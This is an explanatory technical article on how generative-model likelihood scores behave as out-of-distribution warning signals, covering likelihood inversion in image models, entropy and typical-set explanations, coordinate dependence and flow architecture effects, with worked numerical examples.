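# The reliability of generative-model likelihoods as warning signals across deployment settings

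## What a likelihood score is and what it is asked to signal

A generative model learns the patterns in a body of data well enough to produce new examples, such as photographs, sentences, molecules or the movements of a robot arm. Many of these models can also assign an existing input a likelihood, a number for how probable that input is under the patterns the model learned. Engineers have long hoped to use this number as a warning signal. If the model has learned ordinary inputs well, an input with a very low likelihood is probably out of the ordinary, and a system that depends on that input should perhaps stop or call for help.

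The use of density as a warning signal predates most of the models now used to estimate it. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, addressed a problem that limited the use of neural networks in industry, the difficulty of showing that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. He identified novel inputs, which differ significantly from the training data, as an important source of error. He proposed measuring novelty from the density of the training inputs, and tested the method on a system that monitored oil flow in pipelines carrying a mixture of fluids. This paper is usually treated as the origin of density-based novelty detection, but Smyth (1993) took a similar approach in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, pairing a density model of the inputs with a fault-monitoring classifier to handle kinds of fault missing from the training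 data.

### Probability, density and logarithms

Text consists of separate symbols, so a model can give each possible sentence a probability. The probability that a temperature is exactly 20 degrees, to infinitely many decimal places, is zero, so models of continuous data use density instead, which is probability per unit of volume. This volume is a length for a single reading, and has 3,072 dimensions for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel.

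Density can mislead, partly because it depends on units. Recording lengths in metres instead of millimetres multiplies every density by a thousand without changing the data. A region can also have high density but contain little of the data. Suppose 99% of readings are spread evenly over an interval of length 1, and the other 1% over a separate interval of length 0.0001. The density is 0.99 in the long interval and 0.01/0.0001 = 100 in the short one. A score that rewards density will therefore rank the short interval as the most typical, even though it contains only 1% of the readings.

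In practice, everyone uses the logarithm of the likelihood, because multiplying thousands of small probabilities soon gives a number too small for a computer to represent. Adding their logarithms avoids this and ranks the inputs in the same order. With natural logarithms, an input at −10 is about 7 times as likely as one at −12. A likelihood score is this log-likelihood, or a quantity computed from it, used to accept or flag an input. We call inputs from the training distribution familiar and inputs from another distribution unfamiliar; researchers call them "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" (OOD).

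### How each kind of model produces the number

An autoregressive model predicts the input one piece at a time, each piece given the ones before it. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for physicists, write the result as a product:

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A language model calculates the probability of a text by multiplying the probability of each token given the tokens before it, where tokens are words or fragments of words. If the model gives the three tokens of a phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, the phrase has probability 0.04 and log-likelihood −3.2. The network outputs every factor directly, so this is exactly the probability the model assigns, though the model may describe the world poorly.

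A longer text nearly always has a lower total log-probability, so researchers who work with text average over tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. For the phrase above it is exp(3.2/3), or about 2.9. This is the same average uncertainty as a choice among 2.9 equally likely tokens. Low perplexity means that the model assigned high probability to the text's tokens on average.

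Image researchers average as well, over the $D$ colour values of the picture, and they count in bits:

$$\text{bits per dimension}=\frac{-\log p(x)}{D\,\log 2}$$

A lower score in bits per dimension means the model finds the input more likely. The unit comes from data compression. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021) explain in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* that a lossless compressor built on a model can store an input in roughly $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits. They trained PixelCNN, an autoregressive image model, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. New photographs from the same collection averaged 3.12 bits per dimension, or about 9,600 bits per picture, compared with 24,576 for the uncompressed file. Because the score is averaged over the 3,072 values in each picture, a gap of only 0.01 bits per dimension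 is a factor of more than a billion in probability.

A normalizing flow is an invertible network $f$ that turns data into simple noise, usually a Gaussian bell curve in as many dimensions as the data. Anyone can look up the density of the noise. The model then corrects for how much the network stretched or squeezed the space around the input, using the change-of-variables formula:

$$\log p_X(x)=\log p_Z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

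The determinant is the factor by which the network scales a tiny volume around $x$. For example, if $f(x)=2x$ in one dimension, the network doubles lengths, so a noise density of 0.40 at zero gives a data density of 0.80 there. In thousands of dimensions, a general determinant takes too much computation. The flows RealNVP and Glow avoid this by using layers that leave some variables unchanged and rescale and shift the rest, which reduces the determinant to a product of the scale factors. The flow's likelihood is also exact.

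Variational autoencoders offer less. Such a model explains each input through a hidden code $z$, usually much shorter than the input, which a decoder turns into a picture with some Gaussian noise on top. The likelihood is then a sum over every code that might have produced the picture, $p(x)=\int p(x\mid z)\,p(z)\,dz$, and nobody can compute that integral for a realistic network. An encoder instead proposes a range of plausible codes, $q(z\mid x)$, and the model reports a lower bound:

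$$\log p(x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(x\mid z)\right]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\right]$$

The first term rewards codes that reproduce the picture well. The second subtracts a penalty for codes far from the distribution $p(z)$ that the model assumes in advance. Duarte and colleagues warn that the gap between the bound and the true value can be large. For a warning signal it matters more that the gap varies from input to input. It measures how badly the encoder's guess misses the codes that really fit, so an encoder faced with an alien kind of picture can drag the score down for reasons that have little to do with $p(x)$. That may even help to catch the picture, but then the alarm is partly a test of the encoder. Software also estimates the first term from random draws of $z$, so two runs on one input can differ. (Generative adversarial networks, another well-known family,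 give no usable likelihood at all.)

Diffusion models generate data by removing noise step by step. During training, software adds noise to real examples, and the network learns, at each noise level, the direction in which log-density rises fastest. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, showed that the random noising process has a deterministic twin, the probability-flow equation $dx/dt=v_t(x)$, which passes through the same distributions on the way from data to noise. To score an input, a numerical solver follows it along this path from time 0 to its noisy end at time $T$ and adds up the expansion of space on the way:

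$$\log p_0(x_0)=\log p_T(x_T)+\int_0^T \nabla\!\cdot v_t(x_t)\,dt$$

This is the flow formula in continuous form, with the divergence $\nabla\cdot v_t$ in the place of the determinant.

Song and colleagues call the result exact, but in practice the solver takes finite steps, and the divergence is the trace of a $D\times D$ matrix $J$, which takes computation that grows with the square of $D$ to calculate exactly. Most software therefore draws a random vector $n$, often of plus and minus ones, and computes $n^{\top}Jn$, which equals the trace on average over many draws. A single draw takes little computation but gives a noisy estimate. In *StAD*, Jagwani, Thorp and colleagues (2026) measured this noise on a diffusion model of 26 astronomical measurement errors per galaxy, which was small enough to allow the exact calculation. With one random vector, the errors in the log-likelihoods had a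 standard deviation of 6.12. Eight vectors reduced that to 2.14 but took slightly longer than the exact calculation. Their own method, which trains a second network to predict the divergence, ran about twice as fast as the exact calculation, with a standard deviation of 3.41. It gives the same answer every time but has a slight average bias.

Two papers can report different likelihoods for the same picture under the same diffusion network, because the network defines two probability models. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) distinguishes the model given by the random process from the one given by the deterministic equation. The two need not agree unless the network has learned its directions perfectly. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) adds that nobody can evaluate the likelihood of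 the random version exactly, and that the usual training gives no guarantee about the deterministic one. For DDPM, an early diffusion model, Song and colleagues list bounds of 3.70 and 3.75 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, depending on the training objective, and 3.28 from the deterministic (probability-flow) equation. Part of that difference may arise because the bounds treat pixel values as whole numbers, while the equation needs continuous values, so a little random noise is added to fill the gaps between brightness levels.

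### From a score to an alarm

To turn the score into a decision, we choose a threshold $\epsilon$, accept the input if $\log p(x)>\epsilon$, and flag it otherwise. We measure how well this rule works by its false alarm rate, the share of acceptable inputs it flags, and its detection rate, the share of bad inputs it flags.

If three familiar inputs score −10, −12 and −14 and three unfamiliar ones score −11, −15 and −16, a threshold of −13 flags two of the unfamiliar inputs and one of the familiar ones. The detection rate is 2/3 and the false alarm rate is 1/3. Lowering the threshold to −14.5 removes the false alarm and keeps the detection rate at 2/3. But catching the unfamiliar input at −11 requires a threshold above −11, which also flags the familiar inputs at −12 and −14.

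Researchers use the AUROC to compare scores without choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate as the threshold varies, and it equals the chance that a random familiar input scores as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. The six inputs above form nine pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar input. The familiar input at −10 scores higher than all three unfamiliar ones, and those at −12 and −14 each score higher than two. That makes 7 correctly ordered pairs out of 9, an AUROC of 0.78. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that unfamiliar inputs usually score as more familiar than familiar ones. This can happen because some image models give unfamiliar pictures higher likelihoods than familiar ones (likelihood inversion).

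An estimation error with a standard deviation of 6, like the one Jagwani and colleagues found with a single random vector, would put these six scores in almost random order. A constant bias would not change the AUROC, but it would make a threshold chosen with a different estimator inaccurate.

The AUROC does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. This is convenient for a benchmark but less so for an operator, who must use one threshold on a particular stream of inputs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) lists the choice of threshold among the basic challenges of the field. Readers should also check which class a paper counts as "positive". If it is the familiar inputs, the "false positive rate" is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector misses, not the rate of false alarms.

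### Three claims that a low score may have to support

Engineers read a low score as evidence that the input is unlike the training data, that the system's prediction or action will be wrong, or that somebody has tampered with the input. These are separate claims, and a low score is direct evidence only for the first.

The joint probability of an input $x$ and its correct answer $t$ is $p(x,t)=p(t\mid x)\,p(x)$. A classifier learns $p(t\mid x)$, the probability of the answer given the input, whereas the likelihood score measures $p(x)$, the probability of the input itself. A classifier can therefore be accurate on inputs where $p(x)$ is low and inaccurate on inputs where it is high.

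A classifier trained on daylight photographs of road signs may correctly identify a stop sign at dusk with snow on the rim, even though the picture is unlike anything in the training set and gets a low score. On a bright day, the same classifier may misread a faded speed limit sign, 30 for 80, in a picture that looks like thousands it trained on. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes both cases. A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs perfectly will reject the stop sign picture, although it is valid, which makes the system less available, and will let the speed limit error through.

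Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions tend to go together. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) treats detecting them as related but separate problems, and uses the classifier's highest class probability as the signal for both. *DOCTOR* (2021), which presents a method for deciding when to trust a classifier, acknowledges that familiar inputs are more likely to be classified correctly, so catching unfamiliar ones indirectly prevents errors. How well this works depends on the kind of unfamiliarity. If the input belongs to a class the classifier has never seen, every answer it can give is wrong. If the input is unfamiliar because of dusk or snow, the classifier may still be right. Bishop's original work already connected the two problems by studying how the novelty of an input relates to the reliability of the output, a relation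 that has to be measured separately for each system.

How well the same six scores perform depends heavily on what they are used to signal. Suppose the system is wrong on the inputs that score −10 and −15 and right on the other four. If the score signaled error well, the inputs the system got right would score higher than the ones it got wrong. None of the four scores above −10 and three score above −15, so 3 of the 8 right-wrong pairs are in the correct order. The AUROC is 0.38 for error, compared with 0.78 for unfamiliarity.

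A likelihood can reflect tampering in an input's history only if the tampering left an improbable trace. A fraudster who replaces the account number on an invoice with another valid one leaves a text about as probable as the original. Attacks on image classifiers are less clear-cut, because the attacker adds a faint pattern that no camera would produce. *Utilizing Network Properties to Detect Erroneous Inputs* (2020), whose single detector is meant to catch misclassified, unfamiliar, corrupted and deliberately altered inputs, cites an argument that such altered images lie in empty space, contrary to the popular belief that they lie close to the training samples. A good density model has a chance of detecting them if they do lie in empty space, but very little basis for doing so if they lie close to the training samples.

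### What changes from one deployment to another

The type of data strongly affects what a likelihood score means, whichever model produces it. Text can be given exact probabilities, but it varies in length. Images have thousands of dimensions, most of which carry little information about what the picture shows. A table may mix ages, prices and postcodes, and changing the units of one column changes every density.

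The kind of shift also matters, and researchers study different kinds in separate fields. In the usage Salehi and colleagues describe, novelty detection starts from clean examples of one normal class, while anomaly detection has to allow for a few abnormal examples hidden in the training data. In open-set recognition, the new classes come from the same dataset, while out-of-distribution tests often use a different one. Telling cats from house numbers is much easier than telling a healthy scan from a slightly unhealthy one, so a high AUROC on one task is little evidence of good performance on the other.

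Settings also differ in how much harm mistakes cause. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a camera that checks one frame per second will raise about 864 false alarms a day. A 1% rate is tolerable for an archive that sends doubtful records to a clerk, but not for a vehicle that brakes at each alarm. The harm from a missed detection depends on what the system does next with the input.

The reliability of the score also depends on who chooses the inputs. An attacker may know the threshold and can then search for a harmful input that still scores well. Shifts caused by weather or worn-out sensors are not chosen to evade the threshold, so test results on them do not carry over to deliberate attacks.

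Some scores take too long to compute for some uses. A language model can score a text in a single pass. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model of Jagwani and colleagues needed about 980 evaluations of its equation with one random vector and about 250 with their learned divergence, which was about seven times faster overall. Either method is fast enough for an overnight check of a database, but both may be too slow for a robot that must decide several times a second whether to keep moving. *FALCON* (2025) reports a flow that matches a conventional continuous one on a measure of sample quality with less than a hundredth of the function evaluations, but that result doesn't show whether its likelihoods also make good alarms.

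## Image models that score unfamiliar images above their training data

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained deep generative models on photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to their training images. This contradicted the wide expectation among researchers that deep generative models would make Bishop's density test work on images.

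The first experiments used a version of Glow small enough to fit on one graphics processor. One copy was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street. Another was trained on FashionMNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, and tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The images in each test set had the same dimensions as those in the training set. Two more copies, one trained on SVHN and one on MNIST, show how well Glow can score those images after training on them. In the table, fewer bits per dimension means a higher likelihood.

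| Glow trained on | Scored on | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training pictures | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, new pictures | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN, new pictures | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, training pictures | 2.902 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, new pictures | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST, new pictures | 1.262 |

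The CIFAR-10 model assigned house-number images from SVHN an average of 1.075 fewer bits per dimension than CIFAR-10 test images. Over 3,072 colour values, the difference is about 3,300 bits per image, a factor of roughly $10^{994}$ in probability. Because a few outliers can distort an average, Nalisnick and colleagues also plotted the individual scores and found that the whole SVHN distribution had shifted towards higher likelihood.

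A Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, also gave SVHN higher likelihoods than its own training data. One trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, gave much higher likelihoods to SVHN and slightly higher ones to CIFAR-10 than to ImageNet. The effect ran in only one direction, since a Glow trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 higher likelihoods than SVHN. PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder showed the same effect as Glow on two pairs of datasets, scoring digits above clothing when trained on clothing, and house numbers above photographs when trained on photographs.

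The house numbers (SVHN) got their advantage from the log-determinant, the term in the flow formula that measures how much the model stretches space. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore trained a Glow in which this term is the same for every input, but SVHN still scored higher. It also scored higher throughout the training of the ordinary Glow, so stopping early would not have helped. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows left the gap almost unchanged. Images of a single colour received the highest likelihoods of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model.

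Likelihood inversion occurs on some unfamiliar datasets but not others. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports that the likelihood of a variational autoencoder trained on FashionMNIST had an AUROC of 0.165 against MNIST and 0.630 against KMNIST, a set of cursive Japanese characters. Against six other collections, including SVHN, CIFAR-10 and random noise, the AUROC was between 0.979 and 1.000, so the score would have seemed nearly perfect if tested only on those six.

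### Diffusion models

Diffusion models came into wide use after these experiments, and their likelihoods also rank unfamiliar images above training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) computed the likelihood bound of a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC against SVHN was 0.091, meaning that a random CIFAR-10 image scored higher than a random SVHN house number in only about one pair in eleven. The comparison used the training sets of both collections, so the model had learned from the CIFAR-10 images it scored, and this should have raised their scores if it had any effect.

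Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, report a similar failure for the Diffusion Transformer, which uses a transformer as its denoising network. They scored pictures by the diffusion loss, the error the network makes when it removes noise from a picture. This loss is closely tied to the likelihood bound, and it could not detect unfamiliar pictures.

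In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) built a sampler to find the most likely images under a diffusion model. Ordinary random sampling adds a little fresh noise at each denoising step. Their sampler does the same down to a chosen noise level, then stops adding fresh noise, which leads it towards peaks of the density. On CIFAR-10, they compared its output with 512 ordinary samples at several noise levels, and none of the ordinary samples had a higher likelihood.

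On larger pictures, the sampler produced blank images when the fresh noise stopped early, cartoon-like drawings when it stopped midway, and blurry photographs when it stopped late. The training collections contained no cartoons. Karczewski and colleagues also blurred 192 test portraits at six strengths. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and more blur raised it further. Across the blurred and unblurred portraits, the likelihood had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the picture, measured by compressed file size. Blurring most of the portraits widened the range of file sizes, so the correlation may well be weaker among ordinary photographs.

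### Entropy

Pictures with little detail score well, and a short derivation explains why they might do so even under a good model. It comes from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*. Call the familiar distribution $P$, the unfamiliar one $Q$, and the model's density $p$. The entropy $H(P)$ is the average of $-\log P(x)$ over data from $P$, and it is higher for data that are harder to predict. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P\|p)$ is the average of $\log P(x)-\log p(x)$ over the same data. It measures misfit, and it is zero when the model matches $P$ exactly. Writing $\log p(x)$ as $\log P(x)$ minus the difference between them, and taking averages, gives

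$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p]=-\mathrm{KL}(P\|p)-H(P)$$

The same step for $Q$ gives $\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p]=-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p)-H(Q)$, and subtracting one line from the other gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p]=\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p)-\mathrm{KL}(P\|p)+H(Q)-H(P)$$

Likelihood works as a warning signal only if the left side is positive. The difference between the two divergences is usually positive, because a model trained on $P$ tends to fit $Q$ worse. But if the familiar data have much more entropy than the unfamiliar data, $H(Q)-H(P)$ is a large negative number and can outweigh that difference.

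The Glow results allow a rough split of the gap into misfit and entropy. House numbers (SVHN) took 2.057 bits per dimension under a model trained on them and 2.389 under the CIFAR-10 model. Their entropy is the same in both cases, so the difference of 0.332 measures how much worse the CIFAR-10 model fits them. If each model fits its own training collection about equally well, CIFAR-10 has 3.464 − 2.057 = 1.407 bits per dimension more entropy than SVHN. Subtracting the misfit penalty of 0.332 leaves 1.075, the margin by which SVHN outscored CIFAR-10 under the CIFAR-10 model. The same arithmetic for clothing and digits gives a misfit penalty of 0.571 and an entropy difference of 1.696. The split also accounts for the one-way pattern, because misfit and entropy both lower CIFAR-10's score when the model is trained on SVHN.

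A perfect model can invert as well. Let the familiar data follow $N(0,I)$, a Gaussian with variance 1 in every dimension, and let the unfamiliar data follow $N(0,0.25I)$, with the same centre and a quarter of the variance. The model is exactly $N(0,I)$, so $\mathrm{KL}(P\|p)=0$. Per dimension, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms),

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p)=\tfrac12\left(0.25-1-\log 0.25\right)=0.318$$

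$$H(Q)-H(P)=\tfrac12\log 0.25=-0.693$$

The sum is −0.375, so the unfamiliar data score 0.375 nats per dimension higher on average. Over 3,072 dimensions the gap is 1,152 nats, while the standard deviation of the familiar data's scores is only $\sqrt{3072/2}$, or about 39 nats.

In high dimensions, a model that scores unfamiliar inputs higher on average does so almost every time. In this example, the AUROC in one dimension is 0.30, so the familiar input still scores higher 30% of the time. In 3,072 dimensions it almost never does. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show this more generally with Chebyshev's inequality. If unfamiliar inputs score higher by $\mu$ on average, and the difference between a random unfamiliar score and a random familiar score has variance $\sigma^2$, the unfamiliar input scores higher with probability at least $1-\sigma^2/\mu^2$. With the numbers above, that is at least 99.8%.

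Nalisnick and colleagues had already found a similar relation between the real collections. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar average colour values, but SVHN varies less around them, so it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. They approximated the log-density of their constant-stretch Glow by a quadratic curve around the common mean. This approximation predicts a higher score for the collection with the smaller variance, whatever the network's parameter values. They call it crude, because the two means are not identical and a real log-density is not quadratic, but it led them to test the effect of shrinking the variance of images by moving their pixels towards mid-grey. This raised the likelihood of both collections.

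The entropy identity holds for any two distributions with densities on the same space, so no experiment could contradict it. How well it explains the scores depends on how large each term is. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem argue from how complex the pictures look instead of measuring the entropies of the image collections, because estimating entropy in thousands of dimensions is an unsolved problem. The split of the Glow scores above has a similar weakness, because it assumes that two models fit their own data equally well. The identity also stops working if the unfamiliar pictures are impossible under the familiar distribution, a case that matters a great deal for the dispute over perfect models.

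### Typical sets

A Gaussian in many dimensions almost never produces samples near its own densest point. The density of $N(0,I)$ is highest at the origin, but in 3,072 dimensions nearly every sample lies at a distance close to $\sqrt{3072}$, or 55.4, because there is so much more volume further out. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that image models behave in the same way. Familiar pictures would then lie in the typical set, where the negative log-likelihood is close to the entropy, and a picture could be unfamiliar because it scores too high:

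$$\left|-\log p(x)-H(p)\right|\le\epsilon$$

For $N(0,I)$ in $D$ dimensions, this condition becomes $\tfrac12\left|D-\|x\|^2\right|\le\epsilon$, which describes a thin shell. The unfamiliar data from $N(0,0.25I)$ lie at about half the shell's radius, so a test with both an upper and a lower limit catches them easily.

This view helps with an otherwise puzzling fact. Glow gives house numbers higher likelihoods than photographs, yet a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything that looks like a house number. The bits in the table show roughly how that is possible. At 2.057 bits per dimension, there are at most about $2^{6319}$ typical SVHN pictures. Under the CIFAR-10 model each has a probability of around $2^{-7339}$, so together they have about $2^{-1020}$, or $10^{-307}$. A typical photograph is individually far less probable, at $2^{-10641}$, but there are so many more photographs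 that they take practically all of the probability. (The scores vary from picture to picture, so these are orders of magnitude at best.)

Nalisnick and colleagues turned the idea into a test for batches of pictures from the same source. They estimate the entropy from the training set's average score and compare it with the batch's average score. They then draw many random batches from familiar pictures held back from training and set a limit on the difference that 99% of those batches satisfy. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two pictures and all batches of ten, with false alarms on about 1% of familiar batches. With Glow trained on SVHN, it flagged 98% of CIFAR-10 batches of two.

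Other pairs were much harder for the test to detect. With Glow trained on ImageNet, it flagged 2% of CIFAR-10 batches of two, 20% of batches of ten and 74% of batches of 25. PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST gave NotMNIST, a set of letters in printed typefaces, almost exactly the same scores as clothing, and the test flagged only 1% of NotMNIST batches of 25. The scores of CelebA and CIFAR-10 also coincided under a Glow trained on CelebA. The CIFAR-10 average was closer to the entropy estimate than the average for new CelebA portraits, so any threshold that flagged CIFAR-10 would have flagged the portraits too.

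The Gaussian example shows how this can happen if the unfamiliar data keeps its variance of 0.25 but is centred at 0.866 in every dimension. The misfit rises to 0.693 nats per dimension, which exactly cancels the entropy difference, so both kinds of data have the same average log-likelihood. The unfamiliar scores also vary less than the familiar ones, so no threshold on the score can pick them out. Averaging the 3,072 values of each input would separate the two kinds, since familiar inputs average very close to 0. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem raise the same objection in general terms. A typicality test accounts for the entropy of the familiar data but not that of the incoming data, so differences in misfit and entropy can cancel out.

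The test's reliance on batches limits its practical use. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) object in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that most applications do not receive inputs in batches that are all familiar or all unfamiliar. One unfamiliar image among 24 familiar ones would barely change the batch's average.

The Gaussian shell also appears to be too simple a description of what a flow does. Nalisnick and colleagues tried a version of the test that maps each image to Glow's noise space and measures its distance from the shell. For a Glow trained on clothing, this version flagged no MNIST batches of any size, while the test on the full likelihood flagged every batch of ten. Evidently, either the network did not turn its data into exactly Gaussian noise, or the stretching term carried information that the noise lacked.

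### Coordinates

Recording the same data in different coordinates can reverse which of two inputs has the higher density. Suppose waiting times, in minutes, have density $e^{-x}$. A wait of 0.01 minutes then has density 0.99, and a wait of one minute has density 0.37. If the logarithm of the time is recorded instead, the change-of-variables formula multiplies each density by $x$. The density of the short wait drops to 0.0099, while that of the one-minute wait stays at 0.37. A density threshold of 0.1 would therefore accept the short wait when it is recorded in minutes and flag it when it is recorded as a logarithm, though both records hold the same information.

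Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, build a general argument on this. They start from a principle. With unlimited data and a perfect model, whether an event counts as an anomaly should not depend on which invertible coordinates someone used to record it. Density scores violate the principle, and Le Lan and Dinh show how badly with two results:

- For almost any ranking of the inputs that somebody might want, there is an invertible change of coordinates under which the true density produces that ranking. Changing a single coordinate is enough.
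- In two or more dimensions, one can exchange the densities of any normal point and any anomaly while leaving the overall distribution exactly as it was. Training a model to map its data to a standard Gaussian therefore does not fix the density of any individual input.

Typicality tests fail in the same way. An invertible map can spread any distribution with positive density on a convex region evenly over a cube without losing information. Every point in the cube then has density 1 and log-density 0, so every input is typical.

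In another example, about one pixel in a thousand is white, one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey, and the rest are shades of black. The shades of black are spread over a thousand times as much volume in colour space as the white pixels, so white and black have the same density, about $10^{-3}$. The dark grey has density $10^{-4}$, so a density threshold flags only the grey pixels, which look almost black, whereas most people would pick the white pixels as the anomalies.

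This proves that misleading coordinates exist, but not that ordinary pixel values are misleading for telling photographs from house numbers. It also gives no way to predict which pairs of collections will invert, since Glow used the same kind of pixel coordinates for the pairs that inverted and the pairs that did not. Le Lan and Dinh accept that engineers rarely choose features to confuse a detector, but they reply that cameras, image processing and resizing apply transformations that nobody designed with anomaly detection in mind.

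Le Lan and Dinh's argument applies most directly to continuous data. The PixelCNN that Nalisnick and colleagues trained assigns probabilities to whole-number pixel values, which have no volume for a change of coordinates to stretch, yet it still scored unfamiliar images above its training data. For discrete data, Le Lan and Dinh point to a looser equivalent, in which an arbitrary choice of categories or tokens changes the probabilities. That may be a real problem, but it explains PixelCNN's failure less well.

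### Architecture and estimation error

Another group of explanations places the fault in the models. Kirichenko and colleagues looked inside the coupling layers of RealNVP and Glow, which use the pixels they leave unchanged, $x_{\text{id}}$, to shift and rescale the others:

$$y=\left(x_{\text{change}}+t(x_{\text{id}})\right)\cdot\exp\left(s(x_{\text{id}})\right)$$

The layer's log-determinant is the sum of the values of $s$, so training rewards a large scale. But a large scale also magnifies the output, and the Gaussian noise density penalises large outputs. The layer can combine a large scale with a small output only if $x_{\text{change}}+t(x_{\text{id}})$ is close to zero, which means that $-t$ must predict the hidden pixels well. A picture therefore gets a high likelihood whenever the network can predict some of its pixels from the rest.

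Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in any kind of picture. The visible and hidden pixels often alternate like the squares of a chessboard, so every hidden pixel has visible neighbours. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP on images of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits. The model predicted the hidden pixels well in both, and its scales were largest in plain backgrounds and large patches of one colour. SVHN's images of house numbers have many such patches.

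Kirichenko's group then hid the whole top or bottom half of the picture from each layer, so that most hidden pixels had no visible neighbours to predict them from. The first layer predicted its missing half badly, as expected, but the second and third layers reproduced theirs almost perfectly, even for digits, which were not in the training data. One layer had learned to encode information about the top half in the bottom half, where the next layer could use it. The group calls this co-adaptation, and it works for nearly any structured picture.

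These findings led to changes that partly worked. Narrowing the networks that compute $s$ and $t$ limits how much they can copy. On FashionMNIST this put clothing ahead of digits, and narrower networks lowered the digits' likelihood further without changing the clothing's. On CelebA the ranking improved, but SVHN still scored slightly higher than the portraits. A larger improvement came from replacing the pixels with 1,792 features from EfficientNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Flows trained on the features of SVHN or CelebA reached AUROCs close to 1 against the other collections, and a flow trained on CIFAR-10 features reached 0.73 against SVHN. Since 1,792 is more than half of 3,072, the smaller number of dimensions is unlikely to account for this. (On tables of data, whose columns resemble such features more than pixels, their flows ranked familiar data higher from the start.)

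Flows can separate these collections, as Kirichenko and colleagues showed by training them to raise the likelihood of one and lower that of the other. Ordinary training has no such objective. A short proof shows that for any bounded density, finite training set and finite list of unfamiliar images, there is another density with exactly the same values on the training set and arbitrarily high values on the unfamiliar images. Both densities get the same training score, so the architecture and training procedure determine which one the network learns.

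Coupling layers cannot be the whole cause, because PixelCNN, variational autoencoders and diffusion models have none and also score unfamiliar images above their training data. Kirichenko and colleagues studied only flows with coupling layers, though they expected many of their conclusions to extend to other flows. The evidence is still consistent with a broader version of the explanation, in which networks of many designs learn local regularities that nearly all images share. The five Glow models that Nalisnick's group averaged support this version, because all five shared the same bias, whereas random training errors would have differed between models.

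According to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, and to Le Lan and Dinh, *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021), by Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath, assumes that the familiar and unfamiliar distributions do not overlap. If no CIFAR-10 photograph could be an SVHN house number, the true density of photographs is zero at every house number. A perfect model would then score house numbers at minus infinity, so a model that scores them above photographs must have estimated the density wrongly.

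### Density and the odds of being unfamiliar

Even a correct density may answer a different question from the one the operator has. Let $\pi$ be the share of incoming inputs that are unfamiliar and $q$ their density. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a particular input is unfamiliar:

$$\frac{P(\text{unfamiliar}\mid x)}{P(\text{familiar}\mid x)}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

A likelihood score contains only $p(x)$. Li and colleagues point out that, in general, we can't infer anything about this ratio from $p(x)$ alone, because $q(x)$ can vary just as much.

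In one illustration, familiar data come from $N(0,1)$ and unfamiliar data from $N(2,1)$. The inputs −2 and 2 have the same density under the familiar distribution, 0.054, so a perfect model of the familiar data gives them the same score. If half of all inputs are unfamiliar, the odds are about 7 to 1 that an input of 2 is unfamiliar and about 400 to 1 that an input of −2 is familiar.

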